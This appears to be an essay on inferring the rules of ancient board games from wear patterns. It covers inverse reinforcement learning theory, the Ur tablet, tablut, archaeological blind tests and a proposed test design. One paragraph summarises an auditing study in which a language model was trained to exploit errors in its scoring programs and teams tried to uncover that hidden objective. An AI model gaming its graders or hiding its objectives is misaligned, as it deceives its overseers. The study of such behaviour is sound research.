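| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 9.8 | −0.8 | 45% |

In a hundred turns, the player with β = 1 would probably never stay put, the second player would stay put about 14 times, and the third more than half the time.

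The observer can also calculate β and *c* directly. The original board gave β(*c* − 1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. With the edge closed, β(9 − *c*) is the logarithm of the ratio of crossings to stays. Adding the two equations eliminates *c* and leaves 8β. If players cross 86% of the time, the logarithm is about 1.8, so 8β ≈ 4, β ≈ 0.5 and *c* ≈ 5.4.

This calculation needs a known prize and a known cost per line, which fix the scale. It also assumes that β stays the same when the edge is closed, although people may make more mistakes when a familiar route disappears. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that extra environments need not help if nothing connects the way people plan in the two situations. A second worn board would be less useful than a second film because a player who stays put leaves no mark, so the finder would see wear on the centre line without knowing how many turns had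 produced it.

### Experiments that identify the reward

Closing a route is a small example of what Amin and Singh propose in general. They use "representational" for the doubt that comes from the choice of units and from the zero reward, and say it is unavoidable but largely superficial. They call the remaining doubt "experimental". It arises because one environment does not force the agent to reveal enough, and a different environment can remove it.

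In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, that lies on some of the shortest paths. If an experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* no more than 4, and the agent goes to *y*, then *y* has some value to it too. The distances also show roughly how the values of the two squares compare.

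An experimenter who can decide where every action leads needs few experiments to measure how much an agent values each position. The experimenter first arranges the positions in pairs and lets the agent either stay in one or move to its partner. Each round eliminates half the positions, so with 1,000 positions it takes ten rounds to find the best one and another ten to find the worst. Then, in every other position, the agent chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best, the position is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven rounds of adjusting the odds determine every position's value to within 0.01, for a total of 27 experiments. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of positions and ε is the permitted error.

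This recovers the reward function except for its units and an added constant. It requires a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on where it is, and an observer who sees the agent's choice in every position. Amin and Singh consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls. They simulated a grid of 100 squares, with one worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried many single mazes with many settings of a standard IRL method, and even the best combination got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5 points.

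Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough for noisily rational agents, and that a difference in patience can replace a difference in the board. Suppose two players want the same things and both have β = 1 and *c* = 3.2, but one is impatient and counts anything that happens a step later at half its value (γ = 0.5). The patient player goes round the edge about 90% of the time, whether the two edge lines are worth −1 and 9 or 2 and 6. For the impatient player, the edge route is worth −1 + 9/2 = 3.5 in the first case and 2 + 6/2 = 5 in the second. The centre route takes one step, so it is still worth 5.8. The impatient player therefore goes round on about 9% of turns in the first case and 31% in the second, and this difference makes the imaginary scoring square detectable.

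Their theorem covers two agents with the same reward function whose discount factors or environments are "value-distinguishing". To see what this means, let *w* and *w̃* be any changes to the values of the positions in the two environments. Write T(s′|s, a) for the probability that action *a* in position *s* leads to *s*′, and mark the second environment with a tilde. The condition is that the equation

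*w*(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) *w*(s′) = *w̃*(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) *w̃*(s′)

can hold for every position and action only if *w* or *w̃* is the same everywhere. The left side is a change in reward that behaviour in the first environment cannot reveal, and the right side is one that behaviour in the second cannot reveal. If the two never match, except in this trivial way, no important change can escape notice in both. The observer then either recovers the reward function up to a constant or finds that no reward function fits both agents. If none fits, at least one assumption is wrong, and perhaps the two agents do not want the same thing.

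The observer must also know how noisy the agents are. That knowledge determines the units of reward, which Amin and Singh's result leaves open. In practice, the environments must differ by more than the theory requires. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating the policies can badly distort the inferred reward.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. People who know when a task will end act differently as the end approaches, which helps to separate what a step is worth from what it leads to. The observer has to know the reward at the end, and the rewards for individual steps must not change over time. There must also be some number of steps after which the agent could be in any position. A knight moving alone on a chessboard does not meet this last condition, because it changes colour with every move. Adding a constant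 to the rewards on white squares and subtracting the same amount on black ones would not change how the knight moves.

The most direct way to find out about the midpoint would be to offer a player only the first edge step, with no trip to follow. Assuming β = 1, the player should accept 27% of the time if the step is worth −1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind, between fragments of behaviour rather than whole trips, determine the reward of every possible step. The proof requires unlimited answers and relies heavily on the assumed pattern of noise in them.

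### Other boards and pieces

Archaeologists cannot change the board or question the players, but they can sometimes compare different boards on which people played the same game. The Royal Game of Ur is the best-documented case. It is named after Ur, in what is now Iraq, where Leonard Woolley excavated boards of twenty squares in the 1920s from graves of the mid-third millennium BC. Archaeologists have since found more than a hundred later boards, from Iran to Egypt and Crete.

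The board changed shape early in the second millennium BC. It had consisted of a block of twelve squares and a block of six, joined by a bridge of two. Board makers straightened the smaller block so that a single run of twelve squares led down the middle. The Assyriologist Finkel, in *On the Rules for the Royal Game of Ur*, suggests that pieces on the old board may have been safe once they had crossed the bridge and turned the corner, whereas on the new board the opponent could attack them all the way to the end.

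A change like this could help to choose between candidate rulesets, since the right one should fit both boards. But Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the two agents to want the same thing, so the equivalent argument about boards requires the rules to have stayed the same. If the rules changed along with the board, an investigator who combined evidence from both would be looking for a single ruleset when there were two.

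Pieces and dice provide evidence that wear cannot. At Ur, each player had seven identical pieces. Some dice had four corners, two of them marked with inlay, so each die had an even chance of scoring. Others were sticks numbered from one to four. These finds show how many pieces players could use to compete for the squares and that chance helped to decide the moves, but they don't show which way the pieces moved.

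### A cuneiform tablet for the Royal Game of Ur

The only ancient rules for the game come from a clay tablet that a Babylonian scribe named Itti-Marduk-balāṭu copied in 177–176 BC. The British Museum bought it after local people dug it up around 1880. An early catalogue described the text as omens from the flight of birds, and in 1956 a scholar interpreted it as a form of fortune-telling. An older tablet with overlapping text was destroyed in the First World War, but a photograph survived, and a note on the tablet's edge calls its contents a game, "Pack of Dogs". In 1960 Benno Landsberger argued that both tablets concerned a game. According to Time's *Ancient Wisdom*, Finkel came across the museum's tablet in the early 1980s and recognised its subject as he translated it.

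The text lists two knucklebones for dice, one from a sheep and one from an ox, and five pieces named after birds. Each piece comes into play on a particular throw: 2 for the Swallow, 5 for the Storm-bird, 6 for the Raven, 7 for the Rooster and 10 for the Eagle. The text then gives the consequence of landing on a marked square or missing it. If the Rooster lands on the square, the player's side has plenty of fine beer, and if it misses, the side goes short.

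The text never names the board, so Finkel identifies it by elimination. He argues that only two board games were popular in Mesopotamia for long, and he could make no sense of the rules on the board for one of them, the Game of Fifty-Eight Holes. On the later board of twenty squares, the rules produce a working race game. The other side of the tablet also has a diagram of twelve compartments, one for each sign of the zodiac, which matches the board's middle run of twelve squares.

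A letter written to the Assyrian king Assurbanipal in the seventh century BC provides further support. It compares a war to a game in which troops go out from "House 5, House 6, House 7", and shares other phrases with the rules. The writer expected the king to recognise the game without an explanation, so it was probably one of the popular ones. This strengthens the argument by elimination, though the letter does not identify the board either. The letter is better evidence than the fact that the rules make a good game.

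Finkel proposes a route for the pieces but says there is no evidence for it. The text also does not explain how two knucklebones produce the scores. R. C. Bell suggested numbering the faces of each 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives every total from 2 to 10 except 9, but this does not explain why one bone is more than twice the size of the other. Finkel thinks players threw the sheep bone for a number from 1 to 4, and could then throw the ox bone to try to convert it into 5, 6, 7 or 10. The term "marked square" is also uncertain, because it is his interpretation of a sign that more often stands for a small insect and can also mean a ditch.

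The tablet states what the players stood to gain, which a film of the game could not fully show. A film might show players trying hard to land on marked squares without showing what they got for it, or when. But the tablet does not mention tokens or specify when players were paid. Finkel's version, in which players win counters from a pool at each marked square, is a reasonable guess. Players could instead have kept a tally and settled it at the end of the evening. Their total winnings, and therefore their moves, could be the same either way, so the tablet leaves open an ambiguity much like the one at the midpoint of the two-route board.

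The text covers only how pieces enter and what happens at the marked squares, not how to win. The letter seems to go on to describe a win, but the tablet is broken at the crucial word. Finkel assumes that players race to move all their pieces off the end of the board.

The rules also date from more than two thousand years after the boards from Ur, and they use five different pieces instead of seven identical ones. Finkel suspects that a marked square originally just gave the player another throw and that the betting developed later. He also thinks the scribe recorded what was unusual, because everybody in Babylon already knew the ordinary game.

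### Linnaeus and the king in tablut

In tablut, the game that Linnaeus saw in Lapland, a king and eight Swedes start in the middle of an 81-square board, surrounded by sixteen Muscovites. The king tries to escape to the edge. A player captures an enemy piece by trapping it between two of their own. The English translation wrongly exempted the king from this rule.

Ashton (2010), in *Linnaeus's Game of Tablut*, explains how the translator, J. E. Smith, probably came to make the mistake. A later note describes four Muscovites surrounding the king, so Smith may have thought that Linnaeus had made a slip. According to Ashton, that note applies only when the king is on his central throne. Another note requires three attackers when he is right beside the throne, and two are enough everywhere else. In 1913, the historian H. J. R. Murray produced the reconstruction that spread the mistake.

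Some game historians tried to fix the lopsided game by forbidding the king to take part in captures. They found support in an Icelandic saga, where a riddle about the related Viking game mentions a weaponless king. In an earlier manuscript of the saga, however, the other pieces have no weapons. At least two different changes would have made the game fairer, and the Latin text was needed to decide between them.

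Linnaeus did not speak the players' Sámi language, so he inferred the rules in his text from the moves he saw. In one note, an attacker kills a Swede standing between that attacker and the king on his throne. This might be a special rule about soldiers next to a surrounded king, or the throne might count as an enemy. Ashton thinks the throne counts as an enemy, because Linnaeus wrote in his last note that it can block a piece as another piece would.

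Linnaeus did not record who moves first, whether one move can capture several pieces, or what happens if the players keep repeating the same moves. Modern readers also differ on points that he did record. In Ludii's database, four attackers are needed to capture the king on the throne. Anywhere else he is treated like any other piece, without Ashton's exception for the squares beside the throne.

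In *Saami Tablut*, the hobby forum contributor conanlibrarian describes an emerging consensus on the rules but still asks whether a piece is captured when its own player moves it between two enemy pieces. Ashton says it is not. He admits that this rule is not in Linnaeus and bases it partly on a 1587 Welsh manuscript about a related game. That manuscript clearly grants safe passage only to the king, and only if his player says the right word.

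## Testing the inference where the answer is known

Nine configurations matched the wear on the Heerlen stone, but nobody can check whether people in Coriovallum played any of them. In an announcement by Leiden University (2026), Crist says that researchers had never combined AI-driven simulated play with archaeological methods to identify a board game. Crist and colleagues do not report testing their method on a game with known rules. Without such a test, we cannot tell how often it picks the wrong ruleset.

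A proper trial needs a game with known rules, a trace like those archaeologists find, a solver who has not seen the answer, and a score defined in advance. Agreement with an expert is a poor substitute for knowing the answer. Van den Dries (1998), in *Archaeology and the application of artificial intelligence*, tested two computer programs that interpret wear on flint tools. Sixteen of the tools were modern replicas with known uses, but the other ten came from a prehistoric site, so the programs' answers for those ten could only be compared with a professional analyst's. Half of one program's suggestions agreed with the analyst, and the disagreements could have been due to mistakes by either the program or the analyst.

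### Blind tests on stone tools

Researchers who study use wear have checked their inferences against known answers since 1977. One person uses stone tools for tasks such as scraping hide or sawing wood. An analyst who was not there then examines the wear and tries to say how each tool moved and what material it worked. Keeley and Newcomer ran the first of these blind tests to show what a high-powered microscope could reveal.

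In *On the importance of blind testing in archaeological science*, Evans (2014) collected 19 tests and, where the published details allowed, re-marked the answers, counting guesses and partly correct answers as wrong.

| Test | Answers | Movement right | Material right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley and Newcomer | 16 | 75% | 44% | 38% |
| Newcomer and colleagues, 1986 | 50 | 46% | 26% | 14% |
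| Rots and colleagues, 2006, third test | 6 | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| All tests | 642 | 69% | 50% | 43% |

Evans lists Keeley and Newcomer's test under 1979, but this is probably their original test. The 1986 figures include partly correct answers. Counting only fully correct answers, the five analysts named the right material just 6% of the time. According to van den Dries, this test made many archaeologists wary of use-wear analysis. The high score in 2006 came from a test with only six tools and three classes of material, so the analyst had fewer ways to go wrong.

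Critics of the 1986 test complained that some tools had hardly been used. Evans replies that people in the past also used some tools only briefly, and that an analyst cannot know which ones to leave out. Duration did matter across all the tests, as the tools that analysts identified correctly had been used for an average of 32 minutes, compared with 22 for the others.

Scores also depend heavily on how "unknown" answers are marked. Bamforth and colleagues identified the right material for 17 of 29 edges, or 59%, but answered "unknown" for five of the others. Leaving those five out raises the figure to 71%. Evans counts "unknown" as a failure when the purpose is to find a method's weaknesses, but considers it better than a guess in ordinary archaeological work. Evans therefore warns against judging working analysts by the low averages, and adds that the tests differ too much in design to be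 pooled with confidence.

Not every test was properly blind. Vaughan used 32 tools, waited four months until he had supposedly forgotten the details, and then identified 71% of the materials. But he may still have remembered which materials were in the set, even if he had forgotten which tool cut which.

Damage after use can also make wear harder to interpret on an object that has been buried for centuries. Shea and Klenck tumbled some of their tools to imitate trampling. Their accuracy in naming the type of material worked was 69% for untumbled tools, 44% after 15 minutes of tumbling and 47% after 45 minutes. Each group contained 20 attempts or fewer, so these figures are rough. Trampling would be unlikely to produce wear parallel to the lines of a board, such as the wear on the Heerlen stone.

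Most of these tests used flint, and skill with one rock does not always carry over to another. In *‘Blind’ perspectives on microwear formation on southern African lithic raw materials*, Taipale, Lepers and Rots (2026) gave 22 tools made of five kinds of rock to an analyst who knew flint well and quartz a little. The analyst earned points for recognising that a tool had been used, finding the used edge, and identifying the tool's movement and the material it was used on. The success rate was 80% for silicified mudstone and hornfels, which wear somewhat like flint, 72% for quartz, 50% for quartzite and 25% for dolerite, a volcanic rock new to the analyst.

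Under low magnification, the analyst correctly decided that a mudstone tool had cut soft plants, but under high magnification changed the answer to wood because the polish did not look like plant polish on flint. This is another reason to test how Norroy limestone wears before interpreting the Heerlen stone in much detail.

The analysts in the Heerlen study had an easier task than those in these tests, however, because Crist and colleagues needed to know where the surface was worn and roughly how much, not what had worn it. In the test by Taipale and colleagues, the analyst found the used edge on all five hornfels tools but earned only half the available points for naming the materials they had been used on. On dolerite, even the used edges were hard to find.

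Tests on grinding tools are closer to the Heerlen case, because the wear comes from rubbing rather than cutting. In one, *Which analytical framework for the functional analysis of grinding stones*, the archaeologist H. Plisson crushed calcite and dry bone and ground wheat, dry meat and roasted acorns, among other things, for the analysts to identify. In *Learning from blind tests*, Hayes, Cnuts and colleagues (2017) used 15 grinding stones and compared what analysts could infer with and without information about context. They concluded that analysts can identify how people used such stones from use wear and residues, and that residues are especially helpful when there is too little wear. A residue on a game board might show what the counters were made of, but it would not show who was winning.

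Small fragments of a trace can be enough for the inference. In *Towards an understanding of retouch flakes* (2020), Chan, Gibaja and colleagues asked three analysts to examine 40 of the tiny chips that come off a tool during resharpening. The analysts were about as accurate as others had been with whole tools. But Taipale notes in *Blind-testing the quartz microwear method* (2023) that blind tests have also revealed equifinality, where different causes leave similar wear.

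### How people read physical evidence

Psychologists have tested ordinary people on similar problems, but they usually don't measure accuracy. In the cookie-crumb experiment, Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared their model with the participants' average judgement. The correlation of 0.94 shows that the model describes how people reason about crumbs, but it doesn't show whether they reason correctly.

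Chandra and colleagues did the same for single snapshots of an unfinished task, in three behavioural studies. In one puzzle, a figure in a small maze stands beside a green key. People infer that the figure wants the blue gem, because the key would open the way to it. In another, someone is interrupted while stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer has to guess the word.

Their model assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to have come from any moment of the journey. If a five-step journey and a 20-step journey both pass through the observed square, the snapshot is four times as likely to come from the shorter one. Wear has the opposite bias, since every move adds to it. A game of 40 moves leaves about twice as much wear as a game of 20, so a few players who drag out their games can have a large effect on a board. People may therefore be poor at interpreting wear even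 if they are good at interpreting snapshots.

Researchers could measure accuracy by simulating a figure with a known goal and asking participants to infer the goal from what the figure leaves behind. Even a perfect observer would sometimes be wrong. If the crumbs fit two doors equally well, for example, that observer would pick the right door only half the time on average. A fair test therefore has to compare participants with the best achievable accuracy rather than with 100%.

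### AI systems that look for hidden rules and goals

AI researchers have built tests in which the organisers know the answer, though the solver normally gets far more information than a worn board provides. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in 2026, puts an AI agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent sees the screen after each action and can experiment. It has to discover how the game works and what the goal is. Its score depends on the levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so it never has to state the rules.

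In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had a language model write a program that reproduces a game. They checked the program against recorded moves, then used it to search for good moves in new games. The resulting player matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. But the model that wrote the program was given a description of the rules as well as the recorded games, so this mostly tested whether it could turn rules into working code.

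*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is closer to a blind test. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers during training. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams identified the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

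In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic language. They inferred a reward function from the text the models produced and judged it by how well it predicted people's preferences between texts. They also found that different reward functions could account for the same behaviour. A reward function can therefore pass a test like this without being the one used in training.

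### A proposed test on known games

None of these tests starts with the rules of a board game, produces a worn surface and has someone infer the rules from the wear. The test proposed below would do this.

1. Choose games with known rules, in equal numbers from several types.
2. Redraw their boards so that nobody can recognise a game from the pattern of lines.
3. Simulate many rounds of each game and keep the rules secret.
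4. Reduce the play to a noisy amount of wear on each line.
5. Give a separate group, the solvers, only the board, the wear and a list of candidate rulesets. Ask for a probability for each candidate and for "none of these".
6. Reveal the rules and score the answers.

The games could come from the openly licensed collection in *Ludii Games Database* (Crist, Stephenson and Browne, 2022). Equal numbers of each type of game matter because, with the mixture of candidates in the Heerlen study, a solver who always answered "blocking game" would be right at least 86% of the time. The boards need to be disguised because a games historian would recognise a haretavl board. A language model may also have learned the database in training, so a test of AI systems should include some newly invented games.

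The fourth step needs some model of abrasion, and the organisers should try several, because nobody knows the right one. In one possible model, the depth of wear approaches a maximum as the number of moves, *n*, grows:

wear = 1 − exp(−*n*/1,000)

A line with 5,000 moves then has a wear of 0.99 and a line with 500 has 0.39, so a tenfold difference in use becomes a roughly 2.5-fold difference in wear. The organisers would add random error, blur neighbouring lines together and withhold the number of games. If a solver's answers change completely from one plausible model of wear to another, the wear on a real stone can support few conclusions about the game until someone has measured how limestone wears.

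Solvers also shouldn't know how well the simulated players play. Solvers who use the same program as the organisers have a perfect model of the players, which no archaeologist will ever have. Browne and colleagues wanted Ludii's computer players to be strong but ideally about as good as people. Matching people's strength is easier than matching their habits, so the organisers should vary both in the simulated players.

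### Scoring rules, types and predictions separately

The proposed test has three scores because a single overall score would hide what a method is good at. Analysts of stone tools correctly identify how a tool was moved more often than what material it was used on, and a solver may likewise identify the type of game more often than its exact rules.

For exact rules, the organisers check how much probability the solver gave to the true ruleset. A method that produces a list, as the Heerlen study did, needs a different measure, because a longer list is more likely to include the true ruleset by luck. Nine candidates picked at random from 130 would include it 7% of the time, so a method whose lists included it in 60 trials out of 100 would be doing far better than chance. The Heerlen study doesn't give a probability that the true ruleset is among its nine. This success rate would give a rough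 one, as long as the real game resembles the test games and is one of the 130 candidates.

Scoring solvers' predictions of the game type by squared error discourages overconfidence. The organisers subtract the solver's probability for "blocking game" from 1 if the game is a blocking game and from 0 if it is not, then square the result. A solver who always says 50% has an average error of 0.25. A solver who is 90% sure of one type every time, but right only 70% of the time, has the same average error, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

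The last score measures how well the solver predicts play on an altered board. The organisers add or remove a line, simulate the true game again and compare the use of each line with the solver's prediction. On the two-route board, a dislike of the centre and a rule based on a die fitted the same wear but led to different predictions of play if the edge route were longer. Without the altered board, the solver with the wrong explanation would have had a perfect score.

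A solver can also score well on predicting play without being able to identify the rules. If two rulesets always lead to the same play on the original board, the solver can only guess between them, but either one predicts play on the altered board perfectly as long as the alteration does not bring out the difference.

Blind tests on stone tools suggest two further precautions. The organisers should publish every answer, not just the totals, so that others can see which games solvers confuse. Evans found that analysts often mistake wear from wood for wear from bone or antler, so researchers know where they need a better technique. The test also has to be large enough, because a method that succeeds on 24 of 40 games could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

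### Three controls

The first control measures false matches. The organisers give the solver wear patterns that no candidate game produced and count how many candidates still fit. The result would show how strong the nine matches for the Heerlen stone are as evidence.

Scrambling the wear at random can make this control too easy. Suppose players of the two-route board made 10 trips through the centre and 90 round the edge, giving counts of 10 on the centre line and 90 on each of the two edge lines. Two of the three possible arrangements of these counts put 10 on one edge line and 90 on the other. No set of complete trips could produce that, so even a poor method would reject it. A fairer false pattern swaps the counts for the two routes, with 90 on the centre line and 10 on each edge line. On a larger board, the organisers could move pieces at random along connected lines, or use wear from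 an unrelated game.

The second control removes the true game from the candidates and gives the solver no sign that it is missing. Van den Dries did something similar with three of the replica tools, which had been used on materials that neither program covered. The expert system, which followed rules based on experiments, gave no answer for the tools used on shell and on hide with ochre, but attributed the wear from dry clay to soaked antler. The neural network, which had been trained on examples, gave an answer every time, and attributed the wear from shell to soft plants. However, the expert system also gave no answer for four tools used on materials that it did cover.

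In a test on games, the right answer depends on which rulesets the organisers remove from the candidates. If they remove only the exact ruleset and leave its close variants, a solver who picks one of those variants has still learned something useful. If they remove every blocking game, a good solver should answer "none of these". The Heerlen criteria allow for that answer, but nobody has measured how often they would lead a solver to it when it is correct.

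The third control uses human players. Volunteers would learn a game and play it for fun with glass counters on soft limestone, while a camera recorded the moves for researchers to count. The solvers could then work on versions of the same problem that require them to assume more or less.

| Players | What the solver sees | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's own program | Exact line counts | Whether line counts can identify the rules at all |
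| People | Exact line counts | The assumptions about how people choose moves |
| People | The worn stone | Those assumptions, and how moves become wear |

If the score falls sharply between the first and second versions, the computer players are a poor substitute for people. If it falls between the second and third, the problem is the abrasion. The human games would be feasible. If a game lasts five minutes and has 30 moves, 300 games would take 25 hours and produce 9,000 moves. If that is too few to wear the stone, a machine could repeat the recorded moves, although it would probably press more evenly than a person.

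### What the public data already allow

Researchers could run part of this test now. Crist and colleagues released about nine gigabytes of data and software for repeating the Heerlen simulations, under terms that let anyone reuse them. Someone could secretly choose one of the 130 configurations, treat its simulated play as the wear on an imaginary stone, and see which configurations the method selects. The wear should come from half of the 1,000 rounds and the comparison from the other half, because otherwise the hidden configuration would match itself perfectly.

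Before doing this, the researchers would have to turn the Heerlen criteria, which describe one stone, into a general procedure. A rule such as "the most worn diagonal must have at least twice the average use" is easier to apply to any pattern than a judgement made by eye. If judgements by eye remain, whoever makes them must not know which configuration is the hidden one.

Hiding each of the 130 configurations in turn would give a good idea of how well line counts distinguish one variant of haretavl from another. It would show little about how well they distinguish blocking games from other types, because the set contains so few other types, but researchers could add more using Ludii and its database. They could use the same software to produce the false patterns and repeat the simulations with weaker players. They would need new experiments for the games between people and the wear on real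 limestone.
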